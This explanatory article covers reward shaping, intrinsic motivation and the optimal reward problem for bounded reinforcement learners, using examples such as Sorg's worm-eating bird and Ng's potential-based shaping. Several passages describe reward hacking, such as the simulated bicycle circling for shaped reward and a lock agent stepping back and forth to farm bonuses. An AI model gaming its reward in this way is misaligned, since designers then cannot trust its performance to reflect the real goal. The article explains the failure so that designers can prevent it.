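# Reward shaping and intrinsic motivation for bounded reinforcement learners

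## Why a learner that cannot search exhaustively needs extra reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer usually ties to the program's purpose, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. Reward shaping and intrinsic motivation add further rewards to this one. A shaped reward indicates progress, for instance as a bonus for getting nearer the goal. An intrinsic reward comes from the program's own experience, for instance as a bonus for reaching a situation it has rarely seen. Researchers add such rewards because real learners have limited time, memory and planning depth, and often learn slowly or not at all from the designer's reward alone. However, a program may learn to collect the added rewards and neglect the goal.

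### The vocabulary, on a lock with two buttons

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row. At each position, one button is correct, with no pattern across positions, and a wrong press ends the attempt. The learner earns a reward of 1 for opening the lock and nothing otherwise.

The program that presses the buttons is the agent, and the lock is its environment. The state is the agent's current situation, here the number of correct presses so far, which the agent can see. An action is a choice open to the agent, here left or right. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. If the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future, as it does on the lock, researchers call the set-up a Markov decision process.

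The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. That sum can be infinite in a task without an end, so textbooks such as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

At the first position, 19 presses come before the one that opens the lock. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 1 is therefore worth 0.99^19, or about 0.83, and with γ = 0.9 it is worth about 0.14.

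A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state under a given policy. Under a policy that enters the correct code, with γ at 0.99, the values rise from 0.83 at the first position to 1 at the last. An agent that knew these values could open the lock by looking one press ahead. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes learners that predict the return and treat a rise in the prediction as a reward in itself, so they can learn before the task ends.

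The predictions have to come from somewhere, though. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each action in each state, an estimate of the return after taking that action. After every action it updates the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

Here s' is the new state and α is the learning rate. Sorg (2011) runs such an agent in his University of Michigan dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and every entry starting at 0. On the lock, that agent's table would stay all zeros until the lock first opens, because a press that earns 0 and leads to a state whose entries are all 0 leaves its own entry at 0. The first opening raises the entry for the last correct press to 0.1. Credit then moves back one position at a time, so the next time the agent reaches the last position,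 the entry for the press that took it there rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01.

The agent also needs a way to try actions it does not yet rate highly. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and acts at random with probability ε. The first choice exploits what it knows, and the second explores. With ε at 0.1, an agent that has learned the whole code still presses the right button only 95% of the time, so it opens the lock in about 36% of attempts. But an agent that stops exploring too early can settle for a smaller reward. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests its algorithm on a pair of such locks, one worth 0.25 and the other worth 1, so an agent that masters the first and looks no further earns a quarter of what it could.

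### What random search achieves

Before the lock first opens, all the entries are equal, so the greedy choice is also random and ε makes no difference. Twenty random presses are all correct with probability (1/2)^20, or one time in 1,048,576. For a chain of this kind, *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) gives the expected number of failures before the first success as (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of success. Here that is 1,048,575 failures, which take about twelve days at one attempt a second. After 1,048,576 attempts, there is still about a 37% chance that the agent has never opened the lock. Each additional press doubles the expected wait, so a lock with 40 presses would take about 35,000 years on average.

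This failure occurs only in tasks with many steps. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that ε-greedy does respectably when each choice is rewarded immediately. Its total shortfall against the best policy then grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T for the best methods. On a lock of H steps, it needs on the order of 2^H attempts to make progress. Changing the learning algorithm does not help much if exploration stays random. Policy-gradient methods, for example, adjust the policy directly, without a table, towards whatever earned more reward in a sample of attempts. *Curious Explorer* (2021) notes that when the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with depth, the estimated adjustment is zero.

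Researchers call a reward sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. The difficulty is that attempts earn the same return, even if that return isn't zero. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* measures this by running a random policy up to 50,000 times in each of several standard test environments and looking at how much the returns vary. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known to be hard for learning agents, nearly all attempts gave the same return. In Mountain Car, where a car must get out of a valley and loses a point for every step it takes, every random attempt scored −200, the worst score possible under the 200-step limit. In both cases, the agent can't tell from the returns which attempts were better. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the field's central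 obstacles, using the example of a robot arm that registers success only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place.

The lock exaggerates the difficulty of exploration. If the same button is right at every position, a neural network tends to apply what it learns at one position to the rest, and *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* found that ε-greedy then solves the chain. Many real tasks have some similar regularity.

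More importantly, the lock is hard only for an agent that doesn't keep track of what it has tried. An agent that remembers which buttons have failed at each position and never repeats a failure can fail at most 20 times, once per position, so it opens the lock by the 21st attempt. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) finds that, on a similar task of size N, random dithering needs on the order of 2^N attempts, while methods that steer towards what they are unsure of need on the order of N.

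ε-greedy cannot steer in this way because it looks only at average estimates. Say two actions have estimated values of 0 and 2, and the estimate for the first becomes five times less certain. ε-greedy goes on exactly as before. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, raises the share of the first action from 8% to 35%. A preference for the untried makes all the difference on the lock, and a reward that is 0 at every step but the last gives the agent no such preference. One simple place to put it is in the reward.

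### The ways an agent can be bounded

A learner can keep track of the lock with forty table entries, but Othello has roughly 10^28 states, by Sorg's figure, and no agent will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Any practical agent will therefore behave suboptimally in some situations, so it helps to have a standard for judging agents with this limitation.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard of rationality for agents with limited computation. The classical ideal requires the best action at every instant, but choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, so no agent meets the ideal outside trivial environments. Requiring only that a program find the right answer eventually is not much use either, because a chess program of that kind may take 10^50 times too long over a move. Russell and Subramanian's standard starts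 from the machine, which can run only a finite set of programs. The bounded-optimal agent is the one running whichever of those programs does best in the environment at hand. The standard applies to whole programs, and the reward that an agent maximises is part of its program, so the designer can choose the reward with the machine's limits in mind.

These different kinds of limits harm behaviour in different ways. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) isolated several of them in small simulated worlds. In most of these worlds, a bird earns a reward of 1 for each worm it eats.

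- Planning depth: an agent that looks only a few steps ahead cannot tell a good move from a bad one when all the reward lies further off. In a grid of three corridors where food could take eight steps of planning to reach, a bird with a shorter look-ahead moved at random whenever the worm was out of range.
- State representation: an agent that cannot perceive or remember something relevant treats different situations as the same. When the bird could see a worm only by standing on it, and kept no record of where it had looked, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step. A bird moving at random ate 0.006.
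- Model: an agent that plans with a wrong picture of its world repeats the same mistake. One bird's location sensor could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room. It kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other.
- Function approximation: when a table would be too large, the agent estimates values with a formula that lumps similar states together. Coarse lumps spread each lesson further, but they also give one answer where two states call for different ones.
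- Learning rule: a simple rule such as Q-learning wastes some of what each attempt could teach, so the agent goes on acting badly for longer than it needs to.
- Experience: an agent with a short life may never master the behaviour that pays best. Sorg's dissertation has a world where worms are easy to get and worth 0.04, while fish are worth 1 but can be eaten only by an agent that has carried a worm across the grid. The best Q-learning agents he found lived almost wholly on worms in lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, and on fish from 26,000.

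The last two bounds apply to the random button-presser. Its rule for learning and exploring is poor, and it cannot make a million attempts.

### The designer's reward and the agent's

In standard practice, one reward function both scores the agent and guides its learning. Sorg and colleagues separate these roles. The objective reward is the one the designer uses to judge the agent (much of the literature calls it the extrinsic or task reward). The internal reward is the one the agent receives and tries to maximise, and it can differ from the objective reward. The designer usually has to build the component that computes the internal reward because, as Sorg observes, environments seldom supply reward themselves, although textbook diagrams show them doing so. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that makes a given bounded agent score highest on the objective reward.

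The usual way to build an internal reward is to add a pseudo-reward F to the objective reward R. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer judges it on R alone. In Sorg's example, the designer of a chess program cares only about winning, but might also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen, because wins are rare early on and come long after the moves that led to them.

That reward is a shaped reward, because it uses the designer's knowledge of chess. On the lock, a shaped reward might be 0.1 for every correct press. The designer only needs to know that a higher position is nearer to opening, not what the code is, and the agent can now learn each position separately in a few tries. An intrinsic reward for the same lock would reward the agent for pressing buttons it has rarely pressed. This takes even less knowledge of the task and pushes the agent towards the record-keeping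 search that needs at most 21 attempts. Its weakness is that it rewards novelty even when the novelty doesn't help the agent reach its goal.

Reward shaping and intrinsic motivation have separate origins. Shaping came from animal training, and Dorigo and Colombetti applied it to physical robots in the 1990s. Schmidhuber proposed artificial curiosity in 1991, remarking that the ordinary learning machinery would suffice, with "no need for devising a separate system". Barto, Singh and Chentanez combined intrinsic reward with the learning of reusable skills in 2004. The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is less clear than the names suggest, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the subject "murky and controversial". A useful test is whether the reward draws on knowledge of the task, which makes it shaping, or on the agent's own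 history or the state of its learning, which makes it intrinsic.

Either kind of extra reward can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward it receives while doing badly by the objective that the reward stands for. Bahrpeyma cites the classic case, a simulated bicycle from 1998 that received shaped reward for progress and learned to ride in circles. The same thing can happen with the lock if a wrong press moves the agent back one position instead of ending the attempt, and each correct press still earns a reward of 0.1. With γ at 0.99, going straight to the end and opening the lock has a return of about 2.6, while stepping forward and back forever has a return of about 5.0 and never opens the lock. Potential-based shaping, a form of shaped reward that dates from 1999, prevents this by subtracting, each time the agent loses a position, the reward it received for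 gaining that position.

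## Choosing the reward that makes a bounded agent perform best

Suppose the designer of the lock-opening agent has two candidates for its internal reward. One is the objective reward alone, a 1 for opening the lock, and the other adds 0.1 for every correct press. The designer runs the ε-greedy agent for 10,000 attempts with each. With the objective reward alone, the agent has about a 1% chance of opening the lock even once. With the added reward, it soon learns the code and opens the lock more than 3,000 times. The designer can pick the better reward by counting openings, without a theory of why it works.

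### The optimal reward problem

Sorg turns this kind of comparison into a general definition:

$$R_I^* = \arg\max_{R_I \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R_I)\rangle\,\big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of internal rewards the designer considers, and G(R_I) is the agent with the internal reward R_I built in. Running that agent in the environment M produces a history h, which is everything the agent observes and does in its lifetime. U(h) is the objective return of that history, and 𝔼 is the average over all the histories that chance might produce. The optimal internal reward is the one that gives the highest average objective return.

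The definition applies to any agent that uses a reward to plan or learn. If 𝓡 includes the objective reward, the solution does at least as well as the objective reward, since the designer could have chosen that. Internal rewards are compared only by the objective return they produce, so one that leads to reward hacking, like the one that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles, loses the comparison.

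The best internal reward depends on the agent and its lifetime as much as on the task, and it can contradict the designer's preferences. In the world of worms and fish, the designer values fish far more. Yet for lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward Sorg found is high for eating worms and strongly negative for eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have too little time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps, the reward is positive for fish and negative for worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait before it reaches the fish. Agents whose rewards kept the designer's ranking of the two foods switched to fish only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps.

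A reward tailored this closely to one lifetime can be wrong for a longer one. The agent whose internal reward was chosen for 25,000 steps settles on worms and stays with them, so in a longer life it falls behind the agent whose reward was chosen for 26,000 steps.

### Six agents and the gaps between them

Sorg and colleagues used this framework to work out which agents benefit from an internal reward that differs from the objective one. They write θ for everything the designer can set besides the reward, such as the learning rate, the planning depth or the choice of algorithm. They define six agents, which differ in how freely the designer may choose θ and the reward. The designer judges all six by the objective return.

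| | θ fixed in advance | Best θ within the designer's limits | Best θ without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options, so performance cannot fall. This gives the orderings A ⪯ B ⪯ C ⪯ F, A ⪯ D ⪯ E ⪯ F and B ⪯ E, where ⪯ means "performs no better than". These orderings don't show whether B or D is better, that is, whether a designer gains more by tuning the agent or its reward.

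The paper's central claim is that B ≺ E ⪯ C in many environments. That is, under the same limits, the best agent with a well-chosen internal reward outperforms the best agent with the objective reward, and so recovers some of the performance lost to those limits.

Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that there is "no performance difference between E and F". They reason that unbounded agents can already maximise the objective return, so they have no use for a separate reward. This reasoning applies to C and F, the two unbounded agents, but not to E, which is bounded, so "E" is almost certainly a slip for "C". Taken literally, the sentence would mean that a good enough reward always makes up for every limit, and nothing in their experiments suggests this. Their central claim also requires C and F to be equal, since the orderings alone guarantee only that E does not beat F.

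Sorg's dissertation corrects the conjecture by removing the table's left-hand column and stating that the two unbounded agents perform equally well. The corrected version is nearly true by definition, because the unlimited set of agents contains every possible way of choosing actions from past experience, including the best one, and no reward can improve on that. So separate rewards matter less as the designer's limits loosen.

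### Limited planning depth

The first four experiments use the worm-eating bird. In the first, it lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see the worm from anywhere, but it plans only d steps ahead:

$$Q_d(s,a)=\sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_I(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

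The bird estimates T̂(s' | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', by counting the transitions it has seen so far. With the objective reward, every action has a value of 0 when the worm is out of range, so the bird picks an action at random.

Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a recency reward, an intrinsic reward for doing what it has not done lately. If the bird last took a given action in a given state c steps ago, taking it again earns 1 − 1/c, which is 0 after one step, 0.9 after ten, and 0.99 after a hundred. The internal reward was a weighted sum of the recency reward and the reward for eating. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the weights that led to the most worms over 10,000 steps, then measured the result over 200,000 steps in 200 trials.

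At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward can change what it does. At depth 8 and beyond, its plans reach the worm from every square, so the objective reward already produces the best behaviour and the recency reward adds nothing. The recency reward helps most at intermediate depths. In some cases, a bird with the recency reward does at least as well as one with the objective reward that plans two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limit, with the largest gains for agents that can make use of a better reward but are still limited enough to need one.

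### Why a recency reward rescues a bird that cannot see the food

In the second experiment, the bird sees a worm only when standing on it, and does far worse with the objective reward than by moving at random. There is no limit on how far ahead it can plan, but it treats its current observation (its square, whether it is hungry and whether a worm is present) as the whole state, which is enough to explain the failure.

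At the start the bird has never eaten, so all plans look worthless and it wanders at random until it eats a worm. Its model now contains one place where a worm has appeared. The next worm is at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the model predicts no worm there because the bird has either found nothing there or never been there. So the bird goes back to where it ate. Finding the corridor empty, it lowers its estimate of the chance of a worm there from 1 to 1/2, and on later visits to 1/3 and 1/4. The estimate never reaches 0, so the old spot always looks better than anywhere else and the bird keeps returning, although no worm can appear there again until it has eaten one somewhere else. Singh and colleagues ran the same experiment with lifetimes of 10,000 steps and found that the bird ate an average of 1.086 worms per lifetime, compared with 60.51 for random movement.

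The recency reward breaks this loop. The bird earns little for repeating the moves it just made in the old corridor, and more for actions it hasn't taken for longer. Those actions are in the corridors it hasn't checked lately, where the worm may be. If the next corridor is also empty, the reward for searching it drops, and the bird moves on to the third. The rewards for the earlier corridors recover with time, so the bird keeps searching. When it reaches a worm, it is in a state it rarely visits. It hasn't tried any action there for a long time, so the recency reward hardly favours one over another, and the reward for eating determines what it does.

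The best weights found were 0.989 for recency and only 0.147 for eating. Sorg explains that the recency term must be large enough to outweigh the model's false predictions of food as well as encourage exploration. With these weights, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, about twelve times as many as with random movement. An unbounded agent that tracked where the worm could be ate 0.1153. With the recency reward, the bird therefore achieved about 65% of the best possible performance, even though its model was no better at predicting where the food was.

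Most work on exploration bonuses aims to get the agent to the best fixed behaviour quickly, after which the bonus should disappear. Here the bird has to keep exploring for life, because the worm keeps moving and the bird never learns to predict its movements.

### Wrong models and coarse value estimates

In the Dark Room experiment, the bird has a faulty model instead. A worm appears in one of the two right-hand corners, and when the bird eats it, another appears in the opposite corner. One movement in ten fails at random. The short route between the corners passes through the dark room, which has two squares that the bird cannot tell apart. With the objective reward, the bird gets stuck there.

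Sorg and colleagues built an internal reward from three terms. The first is the reward for eating. The second penalises the bird for being where its model has recently been wrong. It uses a moving average of the prediction errors, so that chance errors tend to cancel out and errors from a faulty model tend to remain. Without the averaging, the penalty would also drive the bird away from squares that are merely unpredictable. The third is a novelty bonus that shrinks the more often the bird has tried an action. The model is poor everywhere at first, so without this bonus the penalty would discourage the bird from going anywhere to improve the model.

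The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for novelty. The bird learned to take the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138.

The fourth experiment puts the same bird, with the same three terms, in the Windy world, where a fan blows it away from the worm and any move from the fan's square fails 95% of the time. In the bird's model, its movement doesn't depend on where the worm is, so with the objective reward the bird keeps trying to push past the fan. The best internal reward raised the rate from 0.0335 to 0.0806.

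| World | Random movement | Objective reward | Best internal reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

*Worms eaten per step, averaged over 200,000 steps and 200 trials. In the first row, the reference agent is the unbounded one. In the other two, it is the best agent that avoids the trap.*

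The reference figure for the Dark Room understates what an unbounded agent could do. Such an agent, which Sorg and colleagues did not build, would remember which side it had entered from and would probably walk straight through the room. The internal reward makes the bird avoid a room it cannot handle, rather than teaching the bird to cross it.

The reward chosen for the Dark Room earned 0.0782 in the Windy world, and the reward chosen for the Windy world earned 0.0896 in the Dark Room, as much as the reward chosen there. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave 0.0896 and 0.0801. So the exact weights matter little, and a reward based on the agent's own errors can work in a world it wasn't tuned for. But this is a mild test of transfer, because both worlds have the same structure, with one spot that the model gets wrong and a longer route around it. Sorg and colleagues call the result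 "small and preliminary".

The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test problem that was not designed for the study. A two-link arm hangs from a fixed joint and must swing its tip above a line, but it can apply force only at the joint between the links. The objective return is minus the number of steps needed to do this 50 times, so slow learning lowers the return. A Q-learning agent estimates values by dividing each angle and speed into k bins, so a smaller k makes its estimates coarser.

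The internal reward was a constant plus a multiple of the tip's height h, which runs from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. At k = 2 the value estimates were too crude to use the height, but at every finer resolution it helped, and the best reward was always roughly h − 0.1. At many resolutions, changing the reward improved the score more than any further change to k could. The orderings do not determine whether tuning the reward (agent D) beats tuning the agent (agent B), but in this case it did, at least where resolution was the only part of the agent to tune.

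The Acrobot reward could keep a more capable agent from finishing the task. An agent that could hold the tip just below the line would earn almost 0.4 per step for as long as it stayed there, and because the experiment uses no discounting, it would earn the most by never finishing. The Q-learner evidently didn't learn to do this, since it finished sooner with the height reward than without it. The reward suited this particular learner, but the definition of the optimal reward problem doesn't guarantee that it would suit any other.

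### Evolution in the designer's place

The optimal reward problem began as a question about animals. Evolution favours traits that lead to the most offspring, yet animals seek food, play and novelty from birth, before they could have learned that these things help them reproduce. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, propose that natural selection solves a problem like the designer's. Reproductive fitness takes the place of the objective return, and the best internal reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the animal might be born into.

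They illustrate this with an agent that needs both food and water. Only eating raises its fitness, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and after each drink it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The locations of food and water change between lifetimes. The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best one based only on fitness gave the agent less when it was thirsty than when it was not, although fitness does not count thirst directly. Fitness peaked when this difference was 0.04. When the difference was much larger, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

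Singh and colleagues followed this in 2010 with two experiments. One used the bird that cannot see the worm and measured its fitness by the number of worms it ate. With the best internal reward, the bird ate 408.70 worms in a life of 10,000 steps.

In the other, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid gets food from two boxes. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. No behaviour can raise its fitness during that time, so a reward based on fitness gives it no reason to learn about boxes. The best of 54,000 rewards penalised opening a box less (−0.01) than other hungry states (−0.05). The agent spent the first 10,000 steps opening boxes and running between them, so it had already learned to do this when food appeared. Some other rewards led agents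 to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents often failed to eat the food.

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Eating is closely tied to reproductive success and play only loosely, but both are rewarding because they predict it. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of its world would do best if it cared only about how many descendants it had. Valuing food and sex for their own sake helps only when that understanding is incomplete. This argument is the biological counterpart of the conjecture that an unbounded agent needs no separate reward.

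The experiments are weak evidence about real animals. They show that a search for fitness can produce a reward for play that nobody deliberately put there. However, the researchers chose to let rewards depend on the state of the boxes and the recency of actions, and they searched by trying out rewards systematically rather than by simulating evolution.

### Whether the search is worth its cost

None of these results includes the computation needed to find the reward. In the box experiment with 10,000-step lifetimes, testing 54,000 rewards in 200 environments each takes about 108 billion simulated steps, and the researchers repeated this for several settings of the learning rate and exploration rate. A designer might have used that computing power for a better agent instead. Singh and colleagues respond that they were interested in what good rewards look like, not in finding them efficiently,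 and Sorg leaves weighing the effort against the benefits to future work.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) took up that comparison and distinguished two kinds of benefit. Weak mitigation means that an agent does better with some internal reward than with the objective reward, however much computation it takes to find that internal reward. All the results so far are of this kind. Strong mitigation means that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best agent that uses part of it to learn its own reward beats the best agent that uses all of it to pursue the objective reward. Weak mitigation can still be useful in practice if the designer uses the reward for long enough that the gains outweigh the computation used to find it.

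To test for strong mitigation, they built agents with two layers. The inner layer plans and acts on an internal reward, and the outer layer adjusts that reward according to how much objective reward comes in, in some versions by a gradient method. They then compared agents by computing time per decision. On a small foraging grid, the two-layer agents did better with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the conventional planner did better, and at a planning depth of 11 it behaved optimally. On a larger grid, where the agent already had a correct model of its world, the conventional planner overtook the two-layer agents at about 8 milliseconds. When the agent had to learn its model, the two-layer agents did better at every setting tried, partly because their rewards for exploring helped them learn it faster.

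These grids and the worlds in the earlier experiments are all small, and a reward that helps on nine squares might not help elsewhere. Bratman and colleagues address this by testing their two-layer agent on Othello, a much larger task. At the largest setting, it took nearly twice as long per move as a conventional agent with the same planning parameters. It still won more often when both had the same time per move, because it played well with a shallower search. Each agent played 30,000 games against a single fixed opponent, so the result does not show how well the learned rewards would work against other players.

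The method also failed in one case. In a task where a taxi must collect and deliver passengers, an outer layer that used Q-learning to choose subgoals did well when the inner layer already had a correct model, but badly when the inner layer had to learn one. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the outer layer learned poorly because the inner one kept changing.

Even the equal-time comparisons don't count the thought that people put into designing the reward features. They chose the recency, model-error and height terms after working out what was wrong with each agent. On the small foraging grid, one feature was the distance to the food, which the conventional planner was not given. A planner can also use such information directly to judge the positions where its plans end, though Sorg found that putting it in the reward can work better in some planners. He replies that matching the reward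 to the agent's limits is what he recommends, and that features based on the agent's own experience carry over between environments, as they did between the Dark Room and the Windy world. He also derived one exploration bonus from theory and proved that it leads to efficient learning.

The most serious objection is that an internal reward can already encode a good policy, leaving the agent little to work out. Sorg points out that if the reward is 0 for the action a good policy would take and −1 for any other, even an agent that looks only one step ahead will follow that policy perfectly. He concedes that he did not count the computation needed to produce the reward, and that a reward based on a long history could need a lot of memory.

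The bird that cannot see the worm is a mild case of this. It is handicapped because it does not remember where it has been. The recency reward depends on a record of when the bird last took each action in each state, so it gives the bird a memory that it would lack with the objective reward. In this small world, a designer could instead have improved the agent by letting it remember which of the three corridors it had checked since its last meal. That takes three yes-or-no entries, and an agent that tracks the worm's possible positions this way eats about 50% more. Sorg answers that such an agent has to plan over every combination of what it might know, and larger worlds often have far too many combinations. The recency reward needs only one number for each action in each state, and the bird can keep planning with its existing simple model.

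## Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Few designers can test thousands of internal rewards, so it helps to know in advance that an added reward will not mislead the agent. One family of shaped rewards, defined by a formula from 1999, is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in any task. The formula also explains why the simulated bicycle rode in circles.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They added a small bonus for riding towards the goal. Sorg recounts that the agent rode in circles unless they also penalised it for riding away. Without the penalty, each lap increased the agent's total reward, because it received the bonus for the roughly half of the lap spent heading towards the goal and lost nothing for the rest.

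The penalty must be large enough that circling no longer increases the agent's reward, but if it is too large, the agent may avoid a route that leads away from the goal before leading to it.

### Payments that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the right size. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state is. For moving from s to s', the agent receives the shaped reward

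$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the objective reward. The agent is in effect paid the potential of each state it enters and charged the potential of each state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that this never changes which policies are optimal.

To see why, add up the shaped rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]+\dots$$

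The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of all policies stays the same.

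In the version of the lock where a wrong press moves the agent back one position, a plain reward of 0.1 for each correct press gave a higher return for stepping back and forth forever than for opening the lock. If the designer instead sets a potential of 0.1 times the position, and 0 once the lock is open, the start has a potential of 0, so all returns from there are the same as with the objective reward alone: 0 for stepping back and forth, and 0.83 for going straight to the end.

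Potential-based shaping doesn't make loops more or less attractive, even when the shaping rewards around a loop don't sum to zero. With γ at 0.99, a four-step loop that starts and ends at a state with a potential of 10 earns 0.99⁴ × 10 − 10, or about −0.39. This is the first part of a total loss of 10 that the agent receives from that state whatever it does. If the potential were −10, the same loop would earn about 0.39, but every alternative would also gain 10 in the end.

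Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the agent choose a worse policy in some task. If F does not come from a potential, there must be two routes of equal length between the same two states that earn different totals of shaped reward. Suppose the totals differ by 0.1 and the agent has to choose between these routes. If the objective reward favours the route with the lower total by only 0.05, the agent will take the wrong route.

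This argument works only if we can invent a task. A designer who knows the actual task can use more kinds of shaping reward, since one too small to change which actions are best in that task does no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

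### When the payments fail to cancel

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes only if the task goes on forever. If an attempt ends at step T, the term stays in the return, and it can differ between policies that finish in different places or at different times. Giving every terminal state a potential of 0 removes the term. On the lock, the last press then earns 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, because the agent gives up the potential of 1.9 that it had at the last position. Although this reward for succeeding is negative, the agent's total return is still 0.83, because it already received that potential over the earlier presses.

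This condition is easy to overlook. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's scores as the potential and check the theorem on a task with three states. The agent can move forward twice, which ends the task and gives a reward of 1, or stay at the start with a penalty of 0.1 per step. With γ at 0.9, the best return is 0.9. When every state has a potential of 1, they report a best return of 0.71 and explain the change as −Φ(s₀) plus a remainder that vanishes. The remainder is actually 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, which gives 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. With a potential of 0 at the terminal state, the best return would have been −0.1.

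The best policy happened to stay the same in all four of their tests. A potential of −3 at the terminal state and 0 elsewhere would have changed it, because finishing would then have a return of −1.53, while staying at the start forever would have a return of −1.

The other condition concerns potentials that change over time, for example because the designer learns more about the task as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantee still holds if the formula uses the potential of each state at the time the agent is there:

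$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t+1) - \Phi(s,t)$$

The terms in the sum cancel because the agent gives up the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on entering. Suppose instead that a state's potential is 1 when the agent arrives, and the designer lowers it to 0 before the agent leaves. With γ at 0.99, the agent gains 0.99 on entering and gives up nothing on leaving, so the shaping favours policies that pass through many such states.

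Hounwanou and colleagues' algorithm has this fault too. Their language model splits a task into subgoals and scores each state from 0 to 1 for progress on the current subgoal. The shaped reward for a step uses the same subgoal for both potentials, even if the step completes it. The agent therefore gains a score near 1 for arriving, but when it leaves, it loses only the state's score for the next subgoal, which may be near 0. It keeps the difference, so it can gain reward by completing subgoals that the task does not need. In a separate test on 20 tasks, the model's plans contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the hand-written solutions. The proof wrongly relies on the sum cancelling even when the subgoal changes, and the check on three states includes no such change. Using the new subgoal's score in the first term would repair the formula.

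Changing potentials also cause problems for systems that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, because a stored reward may have been computed from a potential that has since changed. Bahrpeyma lists these stores, called replay buffers, among the features of current systems that affect whether the guarantee still holds. Potentials can even depend on the agent's whole history, and in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert intrinsic rewards into a potential-based form.

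### Help for an agent with a short look-ahead

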